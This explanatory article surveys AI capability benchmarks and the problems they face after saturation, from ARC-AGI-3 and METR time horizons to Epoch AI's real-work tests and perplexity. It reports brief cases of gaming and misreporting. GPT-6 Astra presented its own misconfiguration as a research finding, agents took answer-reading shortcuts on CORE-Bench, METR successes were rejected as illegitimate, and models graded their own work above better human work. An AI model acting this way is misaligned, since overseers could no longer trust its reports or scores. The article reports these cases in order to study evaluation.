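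Part of the rise in scores from 30 per cent in July to nearly 100 in September may come from the new harness. The foundation had already tested Astra when it announced that it would report results from both harnesses, and the GPT-6 figure in its main table matches the Provider Adapter result. Under the Standard harness, the score would have risen to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain for six weeks.

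Which score is fairer depends on what the harness adds. The foundation excluded harnesses from its official results when it launched the test, because people can put their own knowledge of the games into them. A harness that Duke University researchers built around a few of the games provided good evidence for this concern. It raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at zero on another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports Chollet's view that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need task-specific help, since ordinary people don't.

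The Provider Adapter seems different because it supplies memory but no advice about the games. The people who set the human baseline could remember their earlier moves, so a model that can do the same is arguably more comparable to them. The foundation still thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to manage with the Standard harness, which remains the better way to compare models from different companies.

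### How did GPT-6 solve the games?

The foundation's replays show that Astra turned each game into a compact set of symbols and rules. Its notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. One plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a coloured mechanism. In a separate trial that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game, including one that solved mazes and another that predicted where guards would walk.

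With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even when they won. Instead, a leading model tended either to fail to understand a game or, once it had understood the rules, to play about as efficiently as a person.

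In one respect this result is more impressive than it sounds, because a typical person would not finish every game. When the foundation says that humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it.

It is less impressive in another respect, because the score counts only actions inside the game, while Chollet's definition counts all of a system's experience, including its training. A model trained on thousands of similar games could look like a fast learner when it was really well practised. The private games differ from the public ones to make this harder, but the score can't rule it out. The score also leaves out how much thinking a system does and how much a run costs. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

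The test also has a ceiling near the human level, like the imitation test. A machine can score slightly above 100 per cent on a level, but never on a whole game. Two machines that finish every level, one as efficiently as a person and the other in half as many actions, both score 100 per cent, whereas in Turing's game the better machine might lose marks.

The foundation calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most real-world situations.

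### An exam at the edge of knowledge

Chollet tried to remove learned knowledge from his test, while the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI looked for knowledge questions that were too hard for the models. Their benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), has 2,500 expert-written questions in mathematics, the humanities, the natural sciences and other subjects, each with a short or multiple-choice answer that software can mark. They wanted it to replace exams such as MMLU, on which models already scored above 90 per cent, and to be the last broad academic exam with fixed answers that anyone would need.

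The best model scored 8 per cent on the full set in early 2025. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) puts the top score at about 38 per cent in early 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools.

The starting score was low partly because the makers tested candidate questions on the leading models of the time as part of the selection, which favoured questions those models got wrong. A new model with different gaps in its knowledge could do better without knowing more overall. This may explain some of the early gains, but it can't explain a rise to 74.2 per cent.

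Tools also affect scores. A model that can search for sources and run calculations is taking an open-book exam, so its score isn't directly comparable with that of a model answering from memory. The open-book score may be more useful to somebody who wants correct answers, but it is harder to interpret as evidence of what the model knows. Because the questions are public, testers also have to make sure that the model doesn't find the answers online.

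A score of 74.2 per cent leaves some room for improvement, but how much depends on how many of the official answers are right. The exam's makers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on it in October. The exam has outlasted ARC-AGI-3, but it seems unlikely to be the last exam of its kind.

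### Comparing the lifetimes

One rough way to compare these tests is to ask how long each lasted before a leading system scored 90 per cent.

| Test | Introduced | An early score | Time until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 58% (2016) | About 8 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 20% (2020) | Less than 7 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025) | 16 months at most |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% (2026) | Less than 6 months |
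| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% (2025) | Not reached after 22 months |

The early scores aren't strictly comparable, because guessing scores about 50 per cent on a Winograd schema and almost nothing on the others. The ARC tests also had different kinds of entrants, because the contests limited how much computing power a program could use.

The shrinking lifetimes don't show that the tests got worse. ARC-AGI-3 was much harder than a Winograd schema, but the systems tested on it were already strong and their developers had far more money. Its designers were also looking for the next thing those systems couldn't do, which may be only slightly beyond what they can do.

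A test's lifespan can also overstate how long it was useful. For most of the Winograd challenge's eight years, every program scored close to chance, so the test couldn't tell them apart. Nearly all the progress happened between 2018 and November 2019. On ARC-AGI-3, the leading score rose from 7.78 to 99.95 per cent in eight weeks. The item response formula predicts such rapid rises when questions are of similar difficulty, because a small gain in ability takes a system from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

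Benchmarks stay useful for longer when testing weaker systems. The ARC-AGI-3 games no longer separate the best models from one another, but they still separate them from many others. In November 2026, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, although its score of 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 was only two points behind the leaders.

Comparing scores across ARC's versions also tests what a high score means. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78 per cent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. If success on the puzzles had shown a general ability to learn new things, it should have carried over to the games. The model's skill with puzzles was real, but much narrower than intelligence as Chollet defines it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this criticism of his whole approach, arguing that the tests may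 measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

GPT-6's success at the games needs the same check, with a new kind of task that nobody has prepared the model for. ARC Prize says it is considering how to test whether systems can improve themselves and come up with open-ended innovations, but it didn't announce a successor to ARC-AGI-3 in its analysis of GPT-6.

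## Can performance at real work replace conversation as a measure?

The ARC games have fixed rules and clear endings, but many jobs have neither. Some critics of the Turing test have therefore proposed testing machines on work that people are paid to do.

### Jobs and money

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in 2005. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he suggests replacing the Turing test with it. Programs would have to perform jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction they could handle. Nilsson's lecture slides list sample jobs, including receptionist, computer programmer, financial examiner and housekeeping cleaner.

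The test's score is easier to interpret than a win rate, since a machine that scores 40 per cent can do 40 per cent of the jobs on the list. But the list includes manual work, so the test doesn't separate physical from intellectual capacities as Turing's did. A program that could do every office job would still fail at cleaning because it has no body.

Nobody has come close to running the test in full. Mercor, a company that makes AI benchmarks, matched 29 benchmarks to the 923 occupations in a standard US classification. According to Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, only 208 occupations had a task with at least five benchmark questions. The benchmarks covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 in the group that includes doctors and nurses. Mercor looked for public benchmarks that had not saturated, so other tests may cover some of the missing occupations,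 but researchers can't yet calculate Nilsson's fraction even roughly.

In 2023, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "modern Turing test" in which a machine would get $100,000 and have to turn it into $1 million. The steps include inventing a product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and putting the product on sale (Fortune, 2023). Suleyman wanted to find out whether a machine was "capable of making a meaningful impact in the world" (Information Age, *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money*), not whether it was intelligent.

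Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million, and that a simple spreadsheet script could pass by picking mutual funds and waiting. At 7 per cent a year, this would take 34 years. Suleyman's requirement to invent and sell a product rules out the script, but most intelligent people would still fail, so failure is weak evidence about intelligence.

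A single success wouldn't be strong evidence either, because new businesses depend heavily on luck. Estimating a machine's success rate to within 15 percentage points could take about 43 attempts, which would need $4.3 million in seed money. Both 2023 articles present the test only as a proposal.

Researchers have since tried something similar on a much smaller scale. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a benchmark in which an AI agent gets $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing power for each of 21 machine-learning tasks. The agent has to produce a working model and is scored on how well that model performs. Market luck therefore doesn't affect the score, but the agent also doesn't have to find a customer. Stronger agents reliably did better when they had more money.

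### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task.

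The model then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in item response theory, to the model's successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which P is 50 per cent. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model has a 33 per cent chance of finishing a four-hour task and an 80 per cent chance of finishing a half-hour one.

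Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length is therefore only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

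The horizon has a more natural unit than most benchmark scores and no built-in maximum, but the best models have nearly reached the maximum length of the tasks used to measure it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, and reports that the leading horizon doubles about every 129 days. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. As of October, Metavert's table had no newer leading models.

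If the trend had continued, the best horizon would have reached about 60 hours by December 2026. This extrapolation is so far above 16 hours that the current tasks probably can't rank the leading models.

Estimates near the limit are also fragile. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on older models' horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that METR has few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. Metavert adds that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the model had not legitimately done the work.

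METR could add longer tasks, as it did on a smaller scale for *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. But timing three experts on each of 50 new 60-hour tasks would take 9,000 hours of skilled work, and those tasks might be too easy for new models within a year.

A more basic limitation is that METR chose tasks that software can score. These tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs involve other people and knowledge built up over months. METR found that models did substantially worse when people assessed the work as a whole.

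### Work that people have to grade

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of work, including reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and others in the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) estimates that the benchmark took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars to make. Even so, GPT-5.2 matched the professionals shortly after GDPval came out.

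GDPval resembles a three-party imitation test, except that the judge decides which work is better instead of which is human. The machine therefore doesn't have to pass as human, and a win rate above 50 per cent clearly means that judges prefer its work.

Testing models on real work doesn't remove the incentive to please the judge. A grader can see whether a market analysis is well organised, but may not find out for a year whether its forecast was right. When Wen and colleagues trained models on a stand-in for human approval, evaluators accepted more faulty programs even though the models had barely improved. Professional graders should be harder to fool, but a developer who trained on their preferences could still teach a model to produce work that looks professional, so Goodhart's law applies to these tests as much as to conversational ones.

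Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who wrote the February article, argues that GDPval has failed as an early sign of automation because models matched professionals on it while the economy hardly changed. That is only moderate evidence against the benchmark, since companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology. Ho's other, more specific explanation is that benchmark tasks have to be clean and self-contained so that researchers can run them regularly, and real work often isn't.

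*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that GDPval was wrong to choose its fields by their share of the economy, because the most capable models will matter far more in some fields than in others. The paper's own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design and law, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads it. Choosing fields where capable models matter most is sensible for tracking the best models, but it moves further from Nilsson's question, which was about all jobs.

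The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, including game development, architecture and video production. Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs* reports that the projects represent over 6,000 hours of human work, worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators compare the AI agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would accept them.

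In the first results, from 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Scale AI reports that Manus earned $1,720, or about 1.2 per cent of the total value, so it must have succeeded mainly on cheaper projects. Nearly 46 per cent of the failed submissions were below professional standard, and about 36 per cent were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or empty folders. Leading models have improved greatly since then, so these figures don't show what current systems can do.

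An agent's score depends heavily on the choice of work. Mercor asked 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of four tasks from its accounting benchmark, and Barton (2026) reports in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that they averaged about 37 per cent. GPT-5 scored about 69 per cent on the same tasks, yet it completed less than 3 per cent of the freelance projects. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 100 per cent on all 20 of its attempts at the accounting tasks, each in under ten minutes.

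The accounting result is evidence that the model is very reliable on those four tasks. It is weaker evidence of how well the model would do an accountant's job, because the tasks were few and well defined. The human average was also low, and if qualified accountants get most of a test wrong, the test may not closely resemble their normal work.

The scoring rule can account for part of the gap between benchmarks. The freelance marketplace Upwork tested three models on 322 completed jobs, each with 5 to 20 acceptance criteria. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, a job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion marked critical or important. If a job has ten such criteria and a model has an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting each, it completes about 60 per cent of jobs. At 65 per cent per criterion, it completes about 1 per cent.

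Upwork also left out open-ended and complex work, which makes the criteria easier to apply but excludes much of what clients find hard to delegate.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

In February 2026, Ho tested AI systems on parts of his own job instead of a standard benchmark. He asked them to rebuild an interactive economic model, write an article and publish another article online. They failed at all three. The rebuilt model looked convincing but gave wrong predictions, and an agent that was supposed to copy footnotes made them up.

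Epoch AI expanded this into a larger test. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models got about as much background information as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt per task and no human help.

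*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that staff graded models' work by the criteria they would apply to a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65 per cent. A score of 100 would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task, so 65 is still a failure. The remaining 35 per cent may also be the hardest part. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble designing feasible experiments.

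Such work is hard to score automatically. In one pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only for a completed experiment and a written conclusion would have missed the error.

Epoch AI published another round on 17 November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, though the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level expected of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying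 the main findings.

Every model failed every task, but this is less striking than it sounds. Before publishing the October results, Epoch AI had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. If the organisers drop tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. Nilsson's fraction would include the tasks models can do, so it would show progress.

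The 17-point gap may be a real difference that the index misses, but the sample is small. If the November round also had 11 tasks and the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average gap would run from about 0 to 34 points. Repeating each task several times would help separate a model's typical performance from luck on a single attempt.

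The grading also depends on one organisation's taste. When Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, Epoch AI's designers preferred their own simple one, but another employer might have wanted the extra detail. Some subjectivity belongs in the test, though, because a real employee also has to satisfy a particular employer. The staff may also have an interest in finding that machines can't replace them. Blind grading, with human work mixed in, would help check for this bias.

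### The price of realism

Using AI systems as graders would save money, but in the November study the models preferred their own output to better human work. As graders, they might have passed work of their own that the staff failed.

Human grading is manageable when a test is small. Six models doing 11 tasks produce 66 pieces of work, and Epoch AI published two rounds within a month. But having so few tasks also makes the results uncertain.

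Larger tests reduce the uncertainty but are expensive. Suppose one agent completes 2.5 per cent of freelance projects and another completes 5 per cent. Researchers would need about 900 projects per agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, or somewhat fewer if both agents attempted the same ones. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, worth an average of about $600 each. At that average, 900 projects would require more than $500,000 of freelance work, excluding the cost of grading.

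Even automatic scoring can be slow. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day but typically take one to two weeks or longer because equipment breaks and people have to review suspicious successes.

Testing on real work is worth these drawbacks when someone has to decide whether to delegate that work. A company that wants to automate its invoices will learn more from testing a model on 50 of them than from a thousand conversations, even if the result doesn't apply to anyone else. A small set of one employer's tasks is much less suitable for comparing general ability across models.

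### Problems that nobody has solved

Research can provide real work whose answer a model can't have memorised, for example by using a discovery made after the model's training ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which models had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human researchers' improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This first version used only one discovery, and future models may have been trained on the paper.

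Answers to unsolved problems can't leak, because nobody has them yet. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved problems from mathematical research. In mathematics, software can also do much of the grading. If a proof is written in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so an elegant style doesn't improve the grade.

AI systems have now solved problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. In November 2026, an Anthropic model proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company posted a Lean version of the proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result, for now, the year's most important in computational complexity (*VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). OpenAI's models proved that quantum Yang–Mills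 theory, which describes one of the forces inside atoms, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Results like these are much better evidence of mathematical ability than any conversation, and small talk or a well-chosen persona could not have produced them.

Unsolved math problems are harder to use as a measure. A problem can't be reused once its proof is public, and nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved one is. A company may also announce its successes without saying how many other problems it tried. Ten proofs are stronger evidence of ability if the system attempted 20 problems than if it attempted 2,000. When researchers fix the list beforehand, as in Epoch AI's benchmark, the total is known, but most models may score zero for a long time and then several may solve the same problem within weeks.

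Lean can verify a flawless proof of the wrong theorem, so a person also has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes how physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major problems but calls solving them only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians value a hard problem partly for the ideas they develop while working on it, and a company that wants only the solution has little reason to look for a proof that teaches mathematicians anything.

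The medallists' objection is a reason not to treat the number of famous problems solved as a measure of progress in mathematics, though it doesn't weaken the proofs as evidence of what the systems can do. Measuring understanding would require more, such as testing whether mathematicians can use the machine's ideas to solve a different problem themselves. That would take longer than checking a proof, but an explanation that only sounded clear would be less likely to pass.

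## How can progress be measured after a test saturates?

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so no single one can track progress for long. Researchers can combine several benchmarks into one scale, write new questions, or keep the old questions and measure something other than accuracy. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that doesn't use questions.

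### Joining tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks. It borrows the item response formula but treats a whole benchmark as one item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together from published scores. A system gets a higher capability estimate for doing well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable systems do badly on it. These estimates depend on each other, but results from systems that have taken more than one test constrain them.

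Suppose there are three systems and two tests, and nobody has run the old system on the hard test or the new system on the easy one.

| System | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | Not tested | 88% |

Let α be 1 and the old system's capability be 0. The old system scores 50 per cent on the easy test, so that test's difficulty is also 0. The middle system scores 88 per cent on the easy test, which corresponds to a capability two units above the test's difficulty, so its capability is 2. It scores 27 per cent on the hard test, which corresponds to one unit below the test's difficulty, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. The new system scores 88 per cent on the hard test, so its capability is 5. The formula predicts that the old system would score about 5 per cent on the hard test and the new system over 99 per cent on the easy test.

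The comparison depends entirely on the middle system. Without it, adding ten units to both the hard test's difficulty and the new system's ability would still fit every score. GPT-5 mini was a useful link in Epoch AI's data, scoring 78 per cent on a mock mathematics competition and 19 per cent on the much harder FrontierMath.

A saturated test is a poor link because small changes in score near its ceiling cause large changes in the estimates. If the middle system had scored 98 per cent on the easy test and then 99 per cent on a second run, its estimated capability would rise by 0.7 units, and so would the estimates for the hard test and the new system. Near 50 per cent, a one-point change moves the estimate by only 0.04 units.

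The index therefore still needs tests that the best systems haven't mastered. If a new system scored 99 per cent on all 41 benchmarks, the formula would place it high on the scale, but with little precision. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in test design. Questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range with more noise.

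### What does a value of 174 mean?

In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous best was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had earlier found that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate a five-point gain takes about four months.

Fable 5.2's five-point lead was not much larger than the uncertainty in a single model's score. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If newer models' intervals are as wide, the lead was probably real but not certain.

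Two systems can also score nearly the same on the index but differ widely at real work, as GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 did when Epoch AI tried them on its own tasks.

The index's units are another difficulty. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of a point. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170. Epoch AI found that the top score grew about 90 per cent faster over two years than over the previous two, but that figure depends partly on those assumptions. Growth in METR's time horizons, which are measured in hours of human work, also sped up in 2024, but by 40 per cent. The two measures agree that progress accelerated, which is good evidence that it did, but the size of the acceleration remains uncertain.

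The values also depend on which scores are included and how they are grouped. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* got different results after changing the set of benchmarks, adding human baselines and treating each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model. Epoch AI uses a model's best score on each benchmark, which probably favours models that people have tested in many settings.

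### Replacing the questions

Question writers can target whatever current systems get wrong. Facebook's AI researchers built a website called Dynabench to do this in 2020. A person typed questions to a model, looking for one that it would get wrong but other people would get right. Other people then checked the question. Researchers could train a better model on the collected questions and start another round against it.

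Dynabench contributors could adapt to a model's replies, as a judge in an imitation test can. But their goal was to find the model's mistakes, so seeming human did not help it.

As with Humanity's Last Exam, choosing questions this way is unfair to the model the writers were trying to beat. Suppose two equally good models each get 80 of 100 candidate questions right and make their mistakes independently. If the writers keep only the 20 questions the first model missed, it scores zero and the second model gets about 16 right. In practice, models share many weaknesses, so the distortion is usually smaller.

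Other organisers refresh a test without aiming at a particular model. A recent example is CORE-Bench, in which an AI agent has to reproduce the results of a published scientific paper. On its hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the paper's code and data, and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed records of agents' work on the 45 tasks at this level and found errors in 15 and shortcuts in 20. Some shortcuts let an agent read the answer from an existing file. Earlier agents had seldom got far enough to expose these faults.

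The researchers repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added 10 new ones, for a total of 39. The new version was saturated from the start, with one agent solving all 39 tasks and several others solving 38. Refreshing a benchmark can make its scores more trustworthy without making it easier to distinguish the top agents.

Revising a benchmark also breaks the comparison with earlier years. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a score of 26.7 per cent for GPT-5 on CORE-Bench Hard. On the new version, GPT-5 scored 84.6 per cent at the same reasoning setting. The model was the same, but the tasks and the harness had changed. The harness probably accounts for much of the gain, because GPT-5.4 scored 51 per cent on the new version with the older harness and 95 per cent with a newer one.

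Organisers can restore the comparison by keeping some questions from year to year or by running old systems on the new test. Either method links the tests, as the middle system did in the example above. But repeated questions can leak, and companies withdraw old models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Anyone can still run ELIZA, so its win rate can link one imitation test to another, provided judges' ideas about machines haven't changed much between the two.

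### What CORE-Bench still measured

Nadgir and colleagues didn't retire CORE-Bench when its accuracy scores converged. They used it to study other differences between the agents.

The researchers first tested whether success carried over to other fields. Most of the original tasks came from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, so they tried 19 more, mainly from engineering and physics. Twelve agents scored between 84 and 100 per cent. This is good evidence that performance doesn't collapse in less familiar fields, but with so few tasks a moderate drop could go unnoticed. A score of 84 per cent had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 62 to 95. The test also covered only one harness and the same kind of task as before.

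Costs varied more than accuracy. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting each solved 38 of the 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60 per cent less.

To study reliability, the researchers ran five agents five more times and asked them how confident they were in their answers. The agents succeeded in 93 per cent of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32 per cent. Their confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a user could not rely on it to decide which results to check.

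Runs with equal scores could fail on very different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in each of two harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so it failed only one task in both. With a third harness included, it solved every task at least once. The agents' methods also mattered. Attempts to fix a specific fault in the original code succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for attempts to rewrite the code. Agents may have chosen to rewrite the code in harder cases, but the gap was about the same on tasks that were attempted both ways.

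The last study measured how much an agent helped a person. Five of the researchers made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, using GPT-5.4 in 25 attempts and no AI in the other 25. Working without AI took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five of the attempts without AI hit the three-hour limit and none of the attempts with GPT-5.4 did.

The agent did essentially all the work in 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, so the result mostly reflects how fast it works alone and is weaker evidence about collaboration. The study also didn't verify that the reproductions were correct, and its participants were experienced researchers who had helped design the study. Even so, it shows whether a laboratory would save time by using the agent, which accuracy can't show.

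### Perplexity

A benchmark of any kind needs questions, and questions wear out. Perplexity needs only text that a model hasn't seen. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln p

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Developers also call log-perplexity the *loss*. Lower values are better.

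Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 would have a log-perplexity of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5.

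Perplexity also measures imitation, because the right answer is whatever the author wrote, mistakes included. On Turing's sample exchange, which contains a wrong sum, a model that gave that sum some probability would score better than one that always expected correct arithmetic. But perplexity doesn't depend on convincing a judge, and its scale extends past the human level, since a model can predict text better than any person does.

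It does have a limit. If half of all writers follow "a cup of" with "tea" and half with "coffee", the best possible model gives each a probability of 0.5, and its average on that word can't fall below 0.69. In general,

expected log-perplexity = H + KL

A language model's expected cross-entropy loss is H + KL, where H is the unpredictability of the text itself and KL is the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. Training can reduce only KL. Nobody knows H for real text, so we can't tell how much room for improvement is left.

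### A yardstick for the whole industry?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a shared measure for AI companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026), he argues that perplexity has remained a reliable guide while benchmarks have gone stale within months.

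OpenAI published log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). These figures come from computer code that OpenAI had kept out of training (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026), so they measure how well the models predict programs more than how well they predict ordinary prose.

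Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It doesn't capture what the model gains from later reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at solving problems and writing code.

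Kaplan's evidence compares loss with Anthropic's version of the capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but ranks third in capability. OpenAI's graph hardly changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), so it doesn't show the arrival of reasoning models.

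In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress perplexity misses. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year among models of equal perplexity. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress did not show up in perplexity, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 per cent. The analysis also gives some support for using perplexity, because perplexity and release date together predicted the index closely. The leading companies' private models may follow a different pattern.

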